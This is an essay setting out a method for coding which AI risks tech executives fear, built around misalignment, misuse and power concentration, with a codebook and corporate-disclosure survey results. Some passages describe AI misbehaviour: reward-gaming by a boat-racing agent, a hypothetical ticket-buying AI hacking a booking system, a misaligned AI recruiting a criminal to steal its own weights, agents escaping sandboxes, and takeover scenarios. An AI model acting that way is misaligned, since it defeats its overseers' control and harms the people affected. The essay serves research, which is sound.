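# Coding which AI risks an executive fears: misalignment, misuse or power concentration

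## Three different fears about AI and what it means to code them

Executives of artificial intelligence (AI) companies often talk publicly about the dangers of the technology they build. Researchers, journalists and the makers of company rankings use these remarks to describe an executive as more or less worried about AI. That label merges at least three fears: that AI systems will act against human aims, that people will use AI to do great harm, and that AI will put too much power in a few hands. Someone can hold any one of these fears and reject the others. Coding, a method social scientists use to sort statements by written rules, can keep them separate.

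Yann LeCun's views show why that matters, because whether he is worried about AI depends on which danger the question is about. LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and was for years chief AI scientist at Meta. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he calls such fears "extremely destructive" and wrong. But in a 2023 post, reported in The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he warned that a handful of American and Chinese companies could take control of AI platforms, and added: "This is what keeps me up at night." He gave much the same warning in a 2026 keynote at UN Open Source Week, which Belshaw transcribes in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

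### Misalignment, misuse and power concentration

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its makers or users did not intend. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a post on safety work at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gives a small example. Someone asks an AI to buy cinema tickets, and it hacks into the ticketing system and takes seats that other people already hold. The user did not want this but would not have thought to forbid it.

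Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes two ways an AI system's behavior can diverge from what its designers intended. One is specification gaming, where a system follows its instructions literally but not as intended. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent went in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points. The other is goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it once the system is in use.

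Neither mechanism is frightening when only a boat race is at stake. The feared extreme is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and getting there takes several more steps. In the argument that Hadshar reviews, some systems become capable enough to be dangerous, some of those have the wrong goals, they seek power because it helps them reach those goals, and people end up permanently disempowered. In 2023 she judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive" and knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power in this way. She had interviewed six researchers, none of them a sceptic. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the technology as having acted on its own. LeCun disagrees. He blames leaky sandboxes,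 the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and says the agents did what people had asked of them. Even on his account, the cause was bad engineering and not an attacker. Misalignment can cause harm without anyone intending it, and at its extreme the company that built the system loses control along with everyone else.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Suppose a man with a grudge and a little training in biology asks a capable model how to make a virus spread more easily, and the model answers correctly. The model did what he wanted, so it isn't misaligned with him. He can now hurt a great many people, but he gains no lasting control over anybody, so this isn't power concentration either. Hadshar records that the British government, for its 2023 AI Safety Summit, listed misuse by "a bad actor"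 separately from loss of control over advanced systems.

Power concentration means AI giving a company, a government or a small group lasting control over everyone else. In LeCun's version, people come to get nearly all their information through AI assistants owned by a few companies, and because every assistant has biases, those companies end up shaping what whole countries read and argue about. This could happen without any system disobeying its owner or any criminal misusing one. Solving misalignment would therefore not remove this fear, and obedient systems could even make the problem worse. A government that could hand the work of its police and army to machines that never refuse an order would no longer depend on officers who might.

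Real events can combine the three risks, as when a faction uses AI to seize a state, so a coder needs rules for such cases. Separating them still matters in practice because each fear calls for different work.

### What each fear asks a lab to do

Dragan and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's plans for misuse and misalignment side by side. The lab addresses misuse by testing its models for dangerous capabilities, restricting access to those capabilities and guarding its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone with raw access to the weights can get around the safeguards. It addresses misalignment by working on oversight, which means finding ways to tell whether an AI system's answer is good when the system may know more than its judge. It also builds monitors that flag unwanted actions and studies interpretability, or how to make a model's decisions transparent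 to people. Securing the weights does little to give a model the right goals, but monitoring can help with both risks because it can catch a bad action whatever the cause.

That post lists four risk areas (misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks), and power concentration has no heading of its own. LeCun's preferred remedy for power concentration is open release, in which a developer publishes a model for others to run and change. This conflicts with the defence against misuse, because publishing a model's weights gives them to attackers too. But keeping the weights secret leaves control with a few companies, the outcome LeCun fears. In 2023 he went further and argued that regulating open AI research would itself hand the industry to a few companies.

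Even people who share his fear may not think open release is enough. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), an announcement from a coalition of more than 200 organisations that cites LeCun in its support, argues that open weights let most of the world download a model while almost nobody shapes how it is made. The coalition wants many institutions to train advanced models together, with each keeping local control. Someone with the same fear could also favour keeping models closed and constraining their owners through competition law or outside oversight. Two executives can therefore be equally alarmed about AI and want opposite policies on model weights.

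### Statements, codebooks, coders and scores

Coding means assigning statements to defined categories by written rules, so that others can repeat the work. A statement is a passage that a named person said or wrote on a known date, kept with its source. A codebook sets out the rules, with the boundaries of each category and examples. One coder scores each statement using the codebook, and a second can then do the same without seeing the first one's scores. Where they disagree, either the rules are vague or someone has misread the passage.

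Each score is a level of concern, from 0 to 3, about one risk in one dated statement. A coder enters 0 if the speaker dismisses the risk, 1 if they acknowledge it as minor or remote, 2 if they treat it as serious, and 3 if they call it the main danger. If the speaker does not mention the risk, the coder records the score as missing, not 0.

For example, on 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a warning on X after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, with the company's model Claude. Wang found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI without limits (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He also objected to a "handover"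 of society to AI.

A coder would enter 2 for misalignment. Wang plainly treats loss of control as serious, but he does not rank it above other dangers in the quoted remarks, as a 3 requires. His "handover" remark belongs under misalignment rather than power concentration because the power goes to AI, not to a company, a government or a small group. He mentions no attackers, so misuse is also absent.

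The rule about silence matters in this example because coding Wang's two missing scores as zeros would record him as dismissing dangers he had not discussed and would cut his average from 2 to about 0.7.

A leader's concern levels for the three risks form a profile when they are kept separate instead of added up. LeCun's 2023 post alone supports a 0 for misalignment, since he calls the doomsday scenarios "preposterous", and a 3 for power concentration, which he treats as the worst outcome. His average for the two is 1.5, the same as that of an executive who thought misalignment serious (2) and power concentration remote (1). But LeCun wants the strongest models open to everyone, while the other executive might well want access to them restricted.

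### Why code leaders

Chief executives have wide authority over when their companies release models and with what safeguards. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman, who heads OpenAI, says that safety and not business pressure must determine how fast his company moves. He leaves open which danger he means by safety, and the answer could change what he holds back. Outsiders also look to a company's leaders. Forlini notes that after the Hugging Face break-in, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management.

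Leaders' fears may also shape which safety work gets staff, though this is a fairly modest inference. A chief executive who thinks attackers are the main problem has a reason to hire security engineers before interpretability researchers, but budgets, regulators and customers also affect that decision. Chief executives also don't decide alone. Dragan and colleagues describe a safety council at Google DeepMind that recommends measures on advanced AI and a second internal group, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, that reviews projects against the company's principles. A leader's profile is a clue to what a lab will do, but a weaker one where such groups have real influence.

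LeCun objects more bluntly. "Don't listen to CEOs", he told Axios, because they have an interest in exaggerating the power of what they sell. In 2023 he accused several leaders, including Altman, of using safety as a cover for lobbying. He may be right about motives in some cases, but coding can't settle that because it measures what people say in public, not what they privately believe. The statements still matter because legislators and employees act on them, and LeCun himself complains that talk of extinction frightens the public, including teenagers. Separate codes also make his suspicion easier to examine than one overall score would, because they show whether a leader's fear matches the company's business. For example, warnings about misuse suit a company that sells access to closed models, and warnings about concentrated control suited Meta while it was giving its models away.

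### Who the leaders are

Most of the cases come from the heads of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive on 1 December 2026, when Moore (2026), in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, covered his appearance at an Amazon conference. Dario Amodei leads Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, calls Wang his AI chief. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026).

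Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Google's *Featured authors* lists him as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab. LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years (Fortune, 2025), and according to TechCentral.ie he left at the end of that year. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a young company that builds AI systems meant to reason better than today's.

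Because executives change jobs, a coder should record the job a speaker held on the day of the statement, and should not attribute remarks made after the speaker left to the former employer. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he wrote his 2023 post, but he had left that job by the time of his October 2026 interview. Coding the interview as Meta's view would make the company appear to dismiss loss of control less than two months before Wang, its chief AI officer, warned about it.

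## Dividing AI risks into categories a coder can apply

Once a coder knows who spoke, when and in what job, they decide which fear a passage expresses. Researchers and at least one chief executive have published lists of AI risks, and using one would save work. But the lists put seizing power in different categories, so the choice of list changes what an executive appears to fear.

### How three published lists divide the field

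Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks by which party, if any, means harm. Theirs is the full paper behind the Google DeepMind post discussed above, and it has four areas:

- Misuse: a user tells an AI system to do harm, against the wishes of its developer.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend.
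- Mistakes: the system does harm without knowing it. For example, an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and changing one person's behavior or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

The authors chose these areas because each calls for different defences. They warn that the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

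One of the gaps matters a great deal for coding executives' fears. Suppose the head of an AI lab uses the lab's own models to take over a government. The paper defines misuse as use against the developer's intent, so this is not misuse, because he is the developer. The models do what he intends, so it is neither misalignment nor a mistake. The risk is not structural either, since one person could have prevented it by behaving differently. In their shorter post, Dragan and colleagues define misuse as any deliberate use of AI by a human for harmful purposes, which would include this case. The paper's narrower definition suits a company that wants to protect its models from outsiders, but a coder could not use it to record the fear that the company itself is the danger.

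In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei bases his list of AI risks on a thought experiment. He imagines a new country of perhaps 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions for every one of ours, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. He lists autonomy risks (his term for misalignment), misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast technological change. These warnings are the part of the essay a coder can use, though Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends it more for its remedies.

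Amodei therefore treats seizing power as a kind of misuse, alongside building a bioweapon. This makes some sense, because in both cases a person turns an obedient AI against other people. But a coder who recorded only "misuse" would give the same label to an executive who fears terrorists and one who fears dictators. Even LeCun, who supports open release, would be coded as worried about misuse.

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is much more detailed. It holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the definitions of all 24 subdomains in a survey of experts and reproduce them in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

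"Power centralization", one of the 24, belongs to the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, along with unemployment and the energy use of data centres. AI surveillance, censorship and propaganda are in a different domain, malicious actors and misuse. A coder using the MIT list would record a speech about a police state under misuse and a speech about a few firms owning everything under socioeconomic harm, even if both speakers feared rule by a small group.

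The MIT list also has a subdomain called "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through deception, hacking or weapons design. The cause may be malicious people, misaligned systems or failure. Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that harm belongs under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it needs a human to use the AI, and under "dangerous capabilities" if it could happen by any of these routes. They concede that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. This is a serious drawback for a coder trying to keep misuse and misalignment apart.

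### Two questions that separate the three fears

A coder can separate fears of misalignment, misuse and power concentration by asking who benefits from the harm a speaker describes and what they gain.

1. Whose aims does the harm serve, the AI's or a person's? If it serves the AI's aims, the code is misalignment and the coder stops there. Companies and governments count as persons.
2. If it serves a person's aims, is the harm lasting control over others? If so, the code is power concentration. If not, it is misuse.

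Control counts as lasting if, as the speaker describes it, the people under it could no longer end it by ordinary means such as voting, going to court or switching to another product.

A terrorist who uses AI to design a bioweapon falls under misuse, because he pursues his own aims and kills people without ruling them afterwards. A state that uses AI to watch all its citizens and jail its opponents also pursues its own aims, but it gains lasting control, so it falls under power concentration. A police officer who uses the same surveillance system to stalk a former partner falls under misuse. A lab head who uses AI to take over a government falls under power concentration, whether or not his company approves.

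A chatbot maker who sways votes is harder to code. If a speaker imagines a company tilting one election to get a friendlier minister, the code is misuse, because voters can remove the minister next time. If the company could tilt every election from then on, the code is power concentration. Amodei seems to have something closer to the second case in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him warning that AI companies could "brainwash" their huge numbers of users. Nobody has to plan such an outcome for the code to apply, because the rule depends on whose aims the harm serves, not on who intended it. LeCun's scenario of biased assistants therefore counts too.

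An AI takeover also gives someone lasting control over others, but the coder asks first whose aims the harm serves. A takeover serves the AI's aims, so the coder records misalignment and never reaches the question about control. If the coder asked about control first, every warning about AI takeover would count as fear of concentrated power, and the coder could not distinguish leaders who fear AI takeover from those who fear people concentrating power.

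The table shows where the three published lists would put these cases.

| Case | Shah and colleagues | Amodei | MIT repository | Two-question rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist's bioweapon | Misuse | Misuse for destruction | Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse |
| State's AI surveillance of its citizens | Misuse, but only if the developer objects | Misuse for seizing power | Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Power concentration |
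| Lab head takes over a government | No area fits | Misuse for seizing power | Power centralization | Power concentration |
| Chatbot maker sways votes | No area fits | Misuse for seizing power | Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Power concentration if lasting, otherwise misuse |
| AI takeover | Misalignment | Autonomy risks | AI misalignment | Misalignment |

Some cases fit more than one category. Shah and colleagues count a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights as both misuse and misalignment. Under the two-question rule it is misalignment, because the theft serves the AI. The coder adds misuse only if the speaker also warns about what the criminal wants for himself. If a determined attacker gets a model to comply with dangerous requests it was trained to refuse, the code is misuse, because the harm serves the attacker, even though the model's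 maker did not intend it. A faction that uses AI to seize a state is coded only as power concentration, even though it is also misusing AI in the everyday sense.

The coder applies both questions to the speaker's account of an event, not to their own view of what happened. In the Hugging Face break-in, a speaker who thinks OpenAI's agents went after something nobody had asked for is describing misalignment, while LeCun, who blames leaky sandboxes, is describing an accident. Accidents need their own code because the harm serves nobody.

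Misuse and misalignment need separate codes even though both lead to calls for more safety work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the two risks trade off against each other. An AI system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they see techniques that avoid this as possible in principle. If they are even partly right, a leader who worries only about misalignment might favour work that worries a colleague focused on misuse, and a single "worried about safety" code would hide the disagreement.

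### Who would hold the power

Power concentration needs a further split by who the speaker thinks would end up in control: a company, a rival state or the speaker's own government. Amodei names all three in one essay. He writes of authoritarian governments first and then, as Axios reports, calls AI companies "the next tier of risk", because they control the data centres, train the strongest models and talk to tens or hundreds of millions of users daily. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that his central demand is for democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

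The split matters because a remedy for one of these fears can make another worse. Someone who fears a rival state will tend to want his own country's labs to move fast, its army to have the best models and the rival to go without advanced chips. These policies give more power to companies and the government at home. Someone who fears companies might want the state to supervise the labs closely or even own them, which alarms anyone who fears the state. He might instead want open release, as LeCun does, but then rival governments can download the models too. A leader who fears his own government may refuse to sell it surveillance tools, and someone preoccupied with a foreign rival is likely to call that disarmament. An index that scored all of these people "high on power concentration" would be accurate but would do little to help predict which policies they'll support.

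A few conventions keep the holder codes consistent. The speaker's own government is the government of the country where his company is headquartered, and any other government he fears counts as a rival state. The same sentence about the Chinese government would therefore be coded differently for an executive at an American company than for one at a Chinese company. LeCun's 2023 warning goes under company, since he is worried about American and Chinese firms and not their governments. The lab head who takes over a government also goes under company, because his power comes from his company. If a speaker says only that AI will put too much power "in a few hands", the coder records the holder as unnamed rather than guessing. A passage can have more than one holder.

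### Job loss and racing get their own codes

A coder should keep job loss separate from power concentration, as Amodei does with economic disruption and seizing power. People who lose their jobs to AI are worse off, perhaps badly so, but they can still vote, organise and tax the winners. Executives talk a lot about jobs, and the two categories are easy to confuse because the owners of AI gain what workers lose. The MIT definition of power centralization also overlaps with job loss, since it includes an unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality, although the MIT list has a separate entry for inequality and unemployment. If job loss counted as power concentration, an executive who worries about unemployment but not much about who controls AI would get the same code as LeCun.

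Worries about jobs and about lasting control can overlap. Saeri and colleagues' expert survey cites an argument that power is spread around today partly because economies and states need people's labour and consent. If AI replaces that labour, withdrawing it is no longer a threat. A speaker who makes this argument gets both codes.

Racing means AI developers or states competing so hard that they release unsafe systems. MIT calls this "competitive dynamics", and Shah and colleagues would class it as a structural risk. It needs a separate code because it can cause any of the three feared outcomes. A rushed lab may miss signs of misalignment, skimp on security against theft, or win and keep all the power. Leaders also use the word "race" in opposite ways. One says competition is making everybody cut corners and wants the industry to slow down. Another says his country must not lose the race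 to China and wants it to speed up. The coder enters racing for the first speaker, and power concentration by a rival state for the second if he says the rival would gain lasting control. If he mentions only lost sales, his worry is commercial and gets no risk code.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026) used the MIT categories to code which of the 24 risks the world's biggest listed companies publicly acknowledge. The sample was the 100 largest companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The team collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, AI policies and sustainability reports. A language model screened almost 14,000 search results, and a person made the final decision on each.

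The team then used 165 search terms to pull out 7,085 passages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged which AI risks, if any, each passage acknowledged and supplied the words it had relied on. A human reviewer used this evidence to decide whether each company had acknowledged each risk. In a test sample, the model agreed with human coders at least as well as they agreed with each other. Acknowledging a risk meant recognising that it exists or is relevant, whether or not the company was doing anything about it. This yes-or-no code shows whether a company raises a risk but does not measure how serious the company thinks it is.

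Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, and the team estimates that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Thirteen companies in the top 100 develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Of these, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination and only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. Eight acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, the MIT category closest to misuse. No company in the top 100 acknowledged power centralization.

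That zero probably doesn't come from the choice of search terms. Only three of the team's phrases were specific to power centralization, but the search also caught any passage containing "AI", so it had a good chance of finding a warning worded differently. A more likely explanation, also suggested in the paper, is that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect those that harm everyone else. Power centralization gets little attention in public policy too. It was among the five subdomains covered by the fewest documents when the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate a large collection of AI governance documents.

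The study uses the survey of 272 experts from 37 countries to judge whether companies acknowledge the right risks. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

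If companies and governments took no new precautions against AI risks, the experts expected the worst harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks (each 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5), followed by power centralization (3.47) and false information (3.44). These gaps are so small that the order within the top five means very little. The experts expected about as much harm from power centralization as from weapons, but no company in the top 100 mentioned it. They gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions.

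Across 23 risks, Saeri and colleagues found no sign that companies acknowledge most the risks that experts fear most. Spearman's rho, which runs from 1 when two rankings match exactly to −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was −0.16. The team left out the welfare of AI systems because experts had read that question in different ways. With so few risks to compare, the uncertainty is wide, from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data are consistent with a weak positive link but not a strong one.

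The experts gave misalignment and discrimination almost the same chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm, 39.3% and 39.4%. The contrast between 85% and 15% therefore doesn't show that AI developers talk about a mild danger and keep quiet about a grave one. The scores may be close partly because some of the worst misalignment scenarios fell under dangerous capabilities, which would lower the score for misalignment itself. The better argument against the developers is that the experts held them more responsible for addressing misalignment than discrimination. They rated developers of general-purpose AI at 4.9 out of 5 for misalignment, as high as for any risk on the list, and 4.6 for discrimination.

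The experts' answers are also an imperfect benchmark. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Most of the experts came from North America or Europe, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

The company study has two larger limitations as a source on leaders. It covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and with them some of the executives who talk most about catastrophic risk. It also codes companies, not people, and excludes transcripts of interviews and speeches unless a company published them as its official position. Meta, for example, is in the top 100 and so counts as not acknowledging power centralization, yet LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, had warned of this danger in 2023. Neither record is wrong, because an annual report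 and a scientist's post are evidence about different things. The 15% figure is therefore weak evidence of what Zuckerberg or Hassabis thinks of misalignment.

### Few categories or many

The best argument for a long list is that a coder can merge categories later but cannot split them without reading everything again. If someone codes fraud and bioweapons separately, anyone can add them up as misuse. With one misuse code, a reader who cares only about bioweapons cannot tell which passages mention them. A long list also covers fears that three categories would miss, such as bias or loss of privacy, and it makes the results comparable with other studies that use the MIT scheme.

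Long lists of risks leave most categories empty. The 100 largest companies acknowledged an average of 2.9 out of 24 risks, even across whole annual reports and policy documents. An executive answering a question on stage will mention fewer, often in vague words. If he warns about "bad actors", he could mean fraudsters, hackers or propagandists. The MIT list has a different subdomain for each, so the coder would have to guess.

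A long list may still not divide risks in the way a particular study needs. The category "dangerous capabilities", which tops the experts' severity ranking, mixes misuse with misalignment. Saeri and colleagues also point out that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national weapons programmes and lone attackers with off-the-shelf tools. Researchers studying what leaders fear need to know who is behind the harm, and 24 categories organised mostly by type of harm can leave that unclear. The MIT repository's second scheme, which classifies risks by how, when and why they occur, is closer to what they need.

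Three main codes with a few additions are a reasonable compromise. The codebook below builds a leader's profile from misalignment, misuse and power concentration, and divides power concentration by who would hold the power. It records job loss, racing, accidents and other harms separately. Where a passage is specific enough, the coder also notes the matching MIT subdomain. Noting the subdomain takes longer but recovers most of the detail lost by using a short list, and a later researcher can still recode the stored passages into finer categories.

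In every row, the coder follows the speaker's account of the harm and gives each harm in a passage one code, unless the row allows two. Risks the speaker does not mention stay blank.

| Code | Enter it when the speaker describes | Boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment** | Harm that serves an AI system's own aims, which its makers or users did not intend, up to loss of control | Includes AI takeover. If a person is steering the AI, use misuse or power concentration | Wang in November 2026, doubting that humanity could keep control of unconstrained self-improving AI |
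| **Misuse** | A person deliberately using AI to do harm, without gaining lasting control over others | Includes attackers who trick a model into helping them | A terrorist designs a bioweapon with AI |
| **Power concentration: company** | An AI company or its head gaining lasting control over others | Includes a lab head who takes over a government. Market success alone does not count | LeCun in 2023, on a handful of companies controlling AI platforms |
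| **Power concentration: rival state** | A foreign government gaining lasting control through AI | Fear of losing sales to foreign firms does not count | Amodei in 2026, on authoritarian governments |
| **Power concentration: own government** | The government of the country where the speaker's company is based gaining lasting control | A single abuse by one official is misuse | Amodei in 2026, on democracies coming to resemble their autocratic adversaries |
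| **Power concentration: holder unnamed** | Lasting control by "a few people" or "an elite", with no holder named | Do not guess the holder from the speaker's other remarks | "AI could put all the power in a few hands" (invented) |
| **Job loss** (side code) | AI taking jobs, lowering wages or widening inequality | Add power concentration if the speaker says that people lose their hold over those in charge | "Half of these jobs will disappear" (invented) |
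| **Racing** (side code) | Competition pushing developers or states to cut corners on safety | "We must beat China" is not racing. Use rival state if the speaker fears lasting control | "Nobody can afford to slow down and test properly" (invented) |
| **Accident** (side code) | Harm that serves nobody's aims, from error, poor engineering or unreliable systems | If the AI pursued an aim nobody gave it, use misalignment | LeCun in 2026, blaming leaky sandboxes for the Hugging Face break-in |
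| **Other harm** (side code) | Bias, loss of privacy, false information, environmental damage and the like | Note the MIT subdomain if one fits | "Our model may reflect unfair patterns in its data" (invented) |

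## Recording how worried a leader is about each risk

Once a coder knows which risk a passage is about, they record how worried the speaker sounds. They fill in nine fields rather than give a single score, because a leader can think a disaster likely but far off, or very unlikely but so bad that it outweighs everything else. The first six fields describe the speaker's view of one risk, so a speech that covers misalignment and misuse needs two sets of them. The last three apply to the whole speech.

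| Field | Test | What to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Concern level | How dangerous does the speaker say this risk is? | 0 to 3, or blank if the speaker does not mention it |
| Stated likelihood | What chance does the speaker give, and of what event? | The number or words used, with the event |
| Stated severity | What is the worst harm the speaker describes? | The harm in the speaker's terms |
| Time horizon | By when does the speaker say it could happen? | Calendar years, counted from the date of the statement |
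| Emphasis | How much of the statement is about this risk, whatever the speaker thinks of it? | Share of passages, and who raised the subject |
| Proposed remedy | What does the speaker want done about this risk, and by whom? | The action and the actor |
| Date | When did the speaker say it? | The day of the remark, not of a later retelling |
| Venue | Where did the speaker say it? | The event, programme or publication |
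| Audience | Whom was the speaker addressing? | Investors, legislators, the general public and so on |

Coding severity takes care because alarming words have loose meanings. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called AI an "existential risk" in May 2023. Lovely, a journalist who has collected tech executives' remarks on the subject, reports that Schmidt defined the term as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". The coder therefore records the severity as mass death, although most people would take "existential risk" to mean human extinction.

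The coder records a separate time horizon for each risk. In July 2023 Amodei advised against panic over existential risks, which were "not going to happen tomorrow", according to Fortune (2023). Later that month he warned Congress that AI could make it possible to create bioweapons within two to three years, a warning listed by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The coder enters "long term" for existential risks and 2025–2026 for bioweapons.

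The coder records the remedy a leader proposes separately from the leader's level of concern. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wanted limited rules until there was stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by June he was arguing that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". He may have become more worried, or he may have decided that the evidence had arrived. The coder records both remedies with their dates and does not raise his concern level just because the second is tougher.

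The audience field helps readers judge whether a leader is telling people what they came to hear. Amodei seems not to have done so at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, where he explained how hard models are to control before discussing how people might use them.

### Silence is not dismissal

In 2018 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said that an AI overlord that subjugates or kills us was "not something to worry about", so he scores 0 for misalignment. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had apparently said nothing in public about extinction risk when Lovely compiled his list. Brin's score is blank because he could be unworried or very worried.

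Leaders may stay silent about a risk for reasons other than a lack of worry. The Future of Life Institute notes that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, and cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. Coding his silence as 0 would record him as unworried when he may only be following government policy.

Averaging the scores makes the mistake worse. Suppose three leaders each give four interviews, and a coder scores their concern about misalignment in each one, entering a dash if the leader did not mention it.

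| Leader | Interview scores | Average without blanks | Average with blanks as 0 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, –, –, 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 to 2.75 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| C | 0, –, –, – | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2.25 |

If the coder treats blanks as zeros, A and B both average 1.25, although A called the risk serious or worse every time it came up and B mostly played it down. The last column shows what the average would be if every interview where the subject didn't come up were scored 0, and what it would be if they were all scored 3. C's zero looks as reliable as B's 1.25 but is based on one remark.

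Leaving blanks out of the average also introduces bias. Leaders tend to bring up the dangers that worry them, so the average probably overstates how worried A is. The coder should publish the number of scored statements beside any average, as in "2.5, from two of four". With so few scores, printing them all is better still. An average also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, which nobody has shown.

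A blank can mean that a leader was never asked about a risk, or was asked and avoided the question. The coder marks the second case "asked, no answer", since repeatedly avoiding the same question can be informative.

### Counting mentions or judging positions

Political scientists have argued for decades over whether to measure how much a party says about an issue or what it wants done. The Manifesto Project, which codes election programmes from many countries, splits each programme into short statements, assigns each statement to one of 56 categories and calculates the share of the programme in each category. Ian Budge and other defenders of this approach argue that parties compete by emphasising the subjects on which voters trust them, and seldom contradict each other directly. Hardly any party campaigns against clean air, so the share of a programme devoted to the environment is a fair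 guide to how much the party cares about it.

Michael Laver and other critics reply that emphasis differs from position and that researchers should measure position directly, for instance by asking experts to place each party on a scale. If a party adds a long chapter on war to an otherwise unchanged programme, the share devoted to the environment falls, and the party appears to care less about it. Similarly, an AI executive who kept his usual warning about misalignment but started talking at length about jobs would appear less worried about misalignment.

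Each method would misread a leader who brings up a risk to mock it, as LeCun did while he was at Meta. He called worries about AI's existential threat "complete B.S." and argued that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was no concern until someone had at least a rough idea of how to build a machine smarter than a house cat. In a hypothetical talk like this with 40 passages, 12 might ridicule AI takeover and four might warn that a few companies will control everyone's information. A coder who counts mentions would score misalignment at 30% and power concentration at 10%, and wrongly conclude that the speaker fears takeover most.

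A coder who scores only positions records the fears correctly, with 0 for misalignment and perhaps 3 for power concentration. But an executive who dismisses misalignment in half a sentence would also get a 0, so the score hides the fact that this speaker spent three times as long attacking the fear of misalignment as explaining the fear of power concentration. Someone who works that hard to rebut a worry probably thinks it influences lawmakers or the public, and a reader would want to know that.

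Counting mentions makes sense if people rarely speak against an issue, but on AI risk they often do. The Manifesto Project partly allows for this with paired categories, such as favourable and unfavourable mentions of the military. A separate concern level also allows for it, since the coder can enter 30% for emphasis and 0 for concern when a leader often brings up a risk to dismiss it. The Future of Life Institute's notes on AI companies don't always separate emphasis from concern. They record that Meta and its leadership "rarely address extreme risks", and then that Zuckerberg and LeCun offer the strongest counter-narrative to such concerns among major companies.

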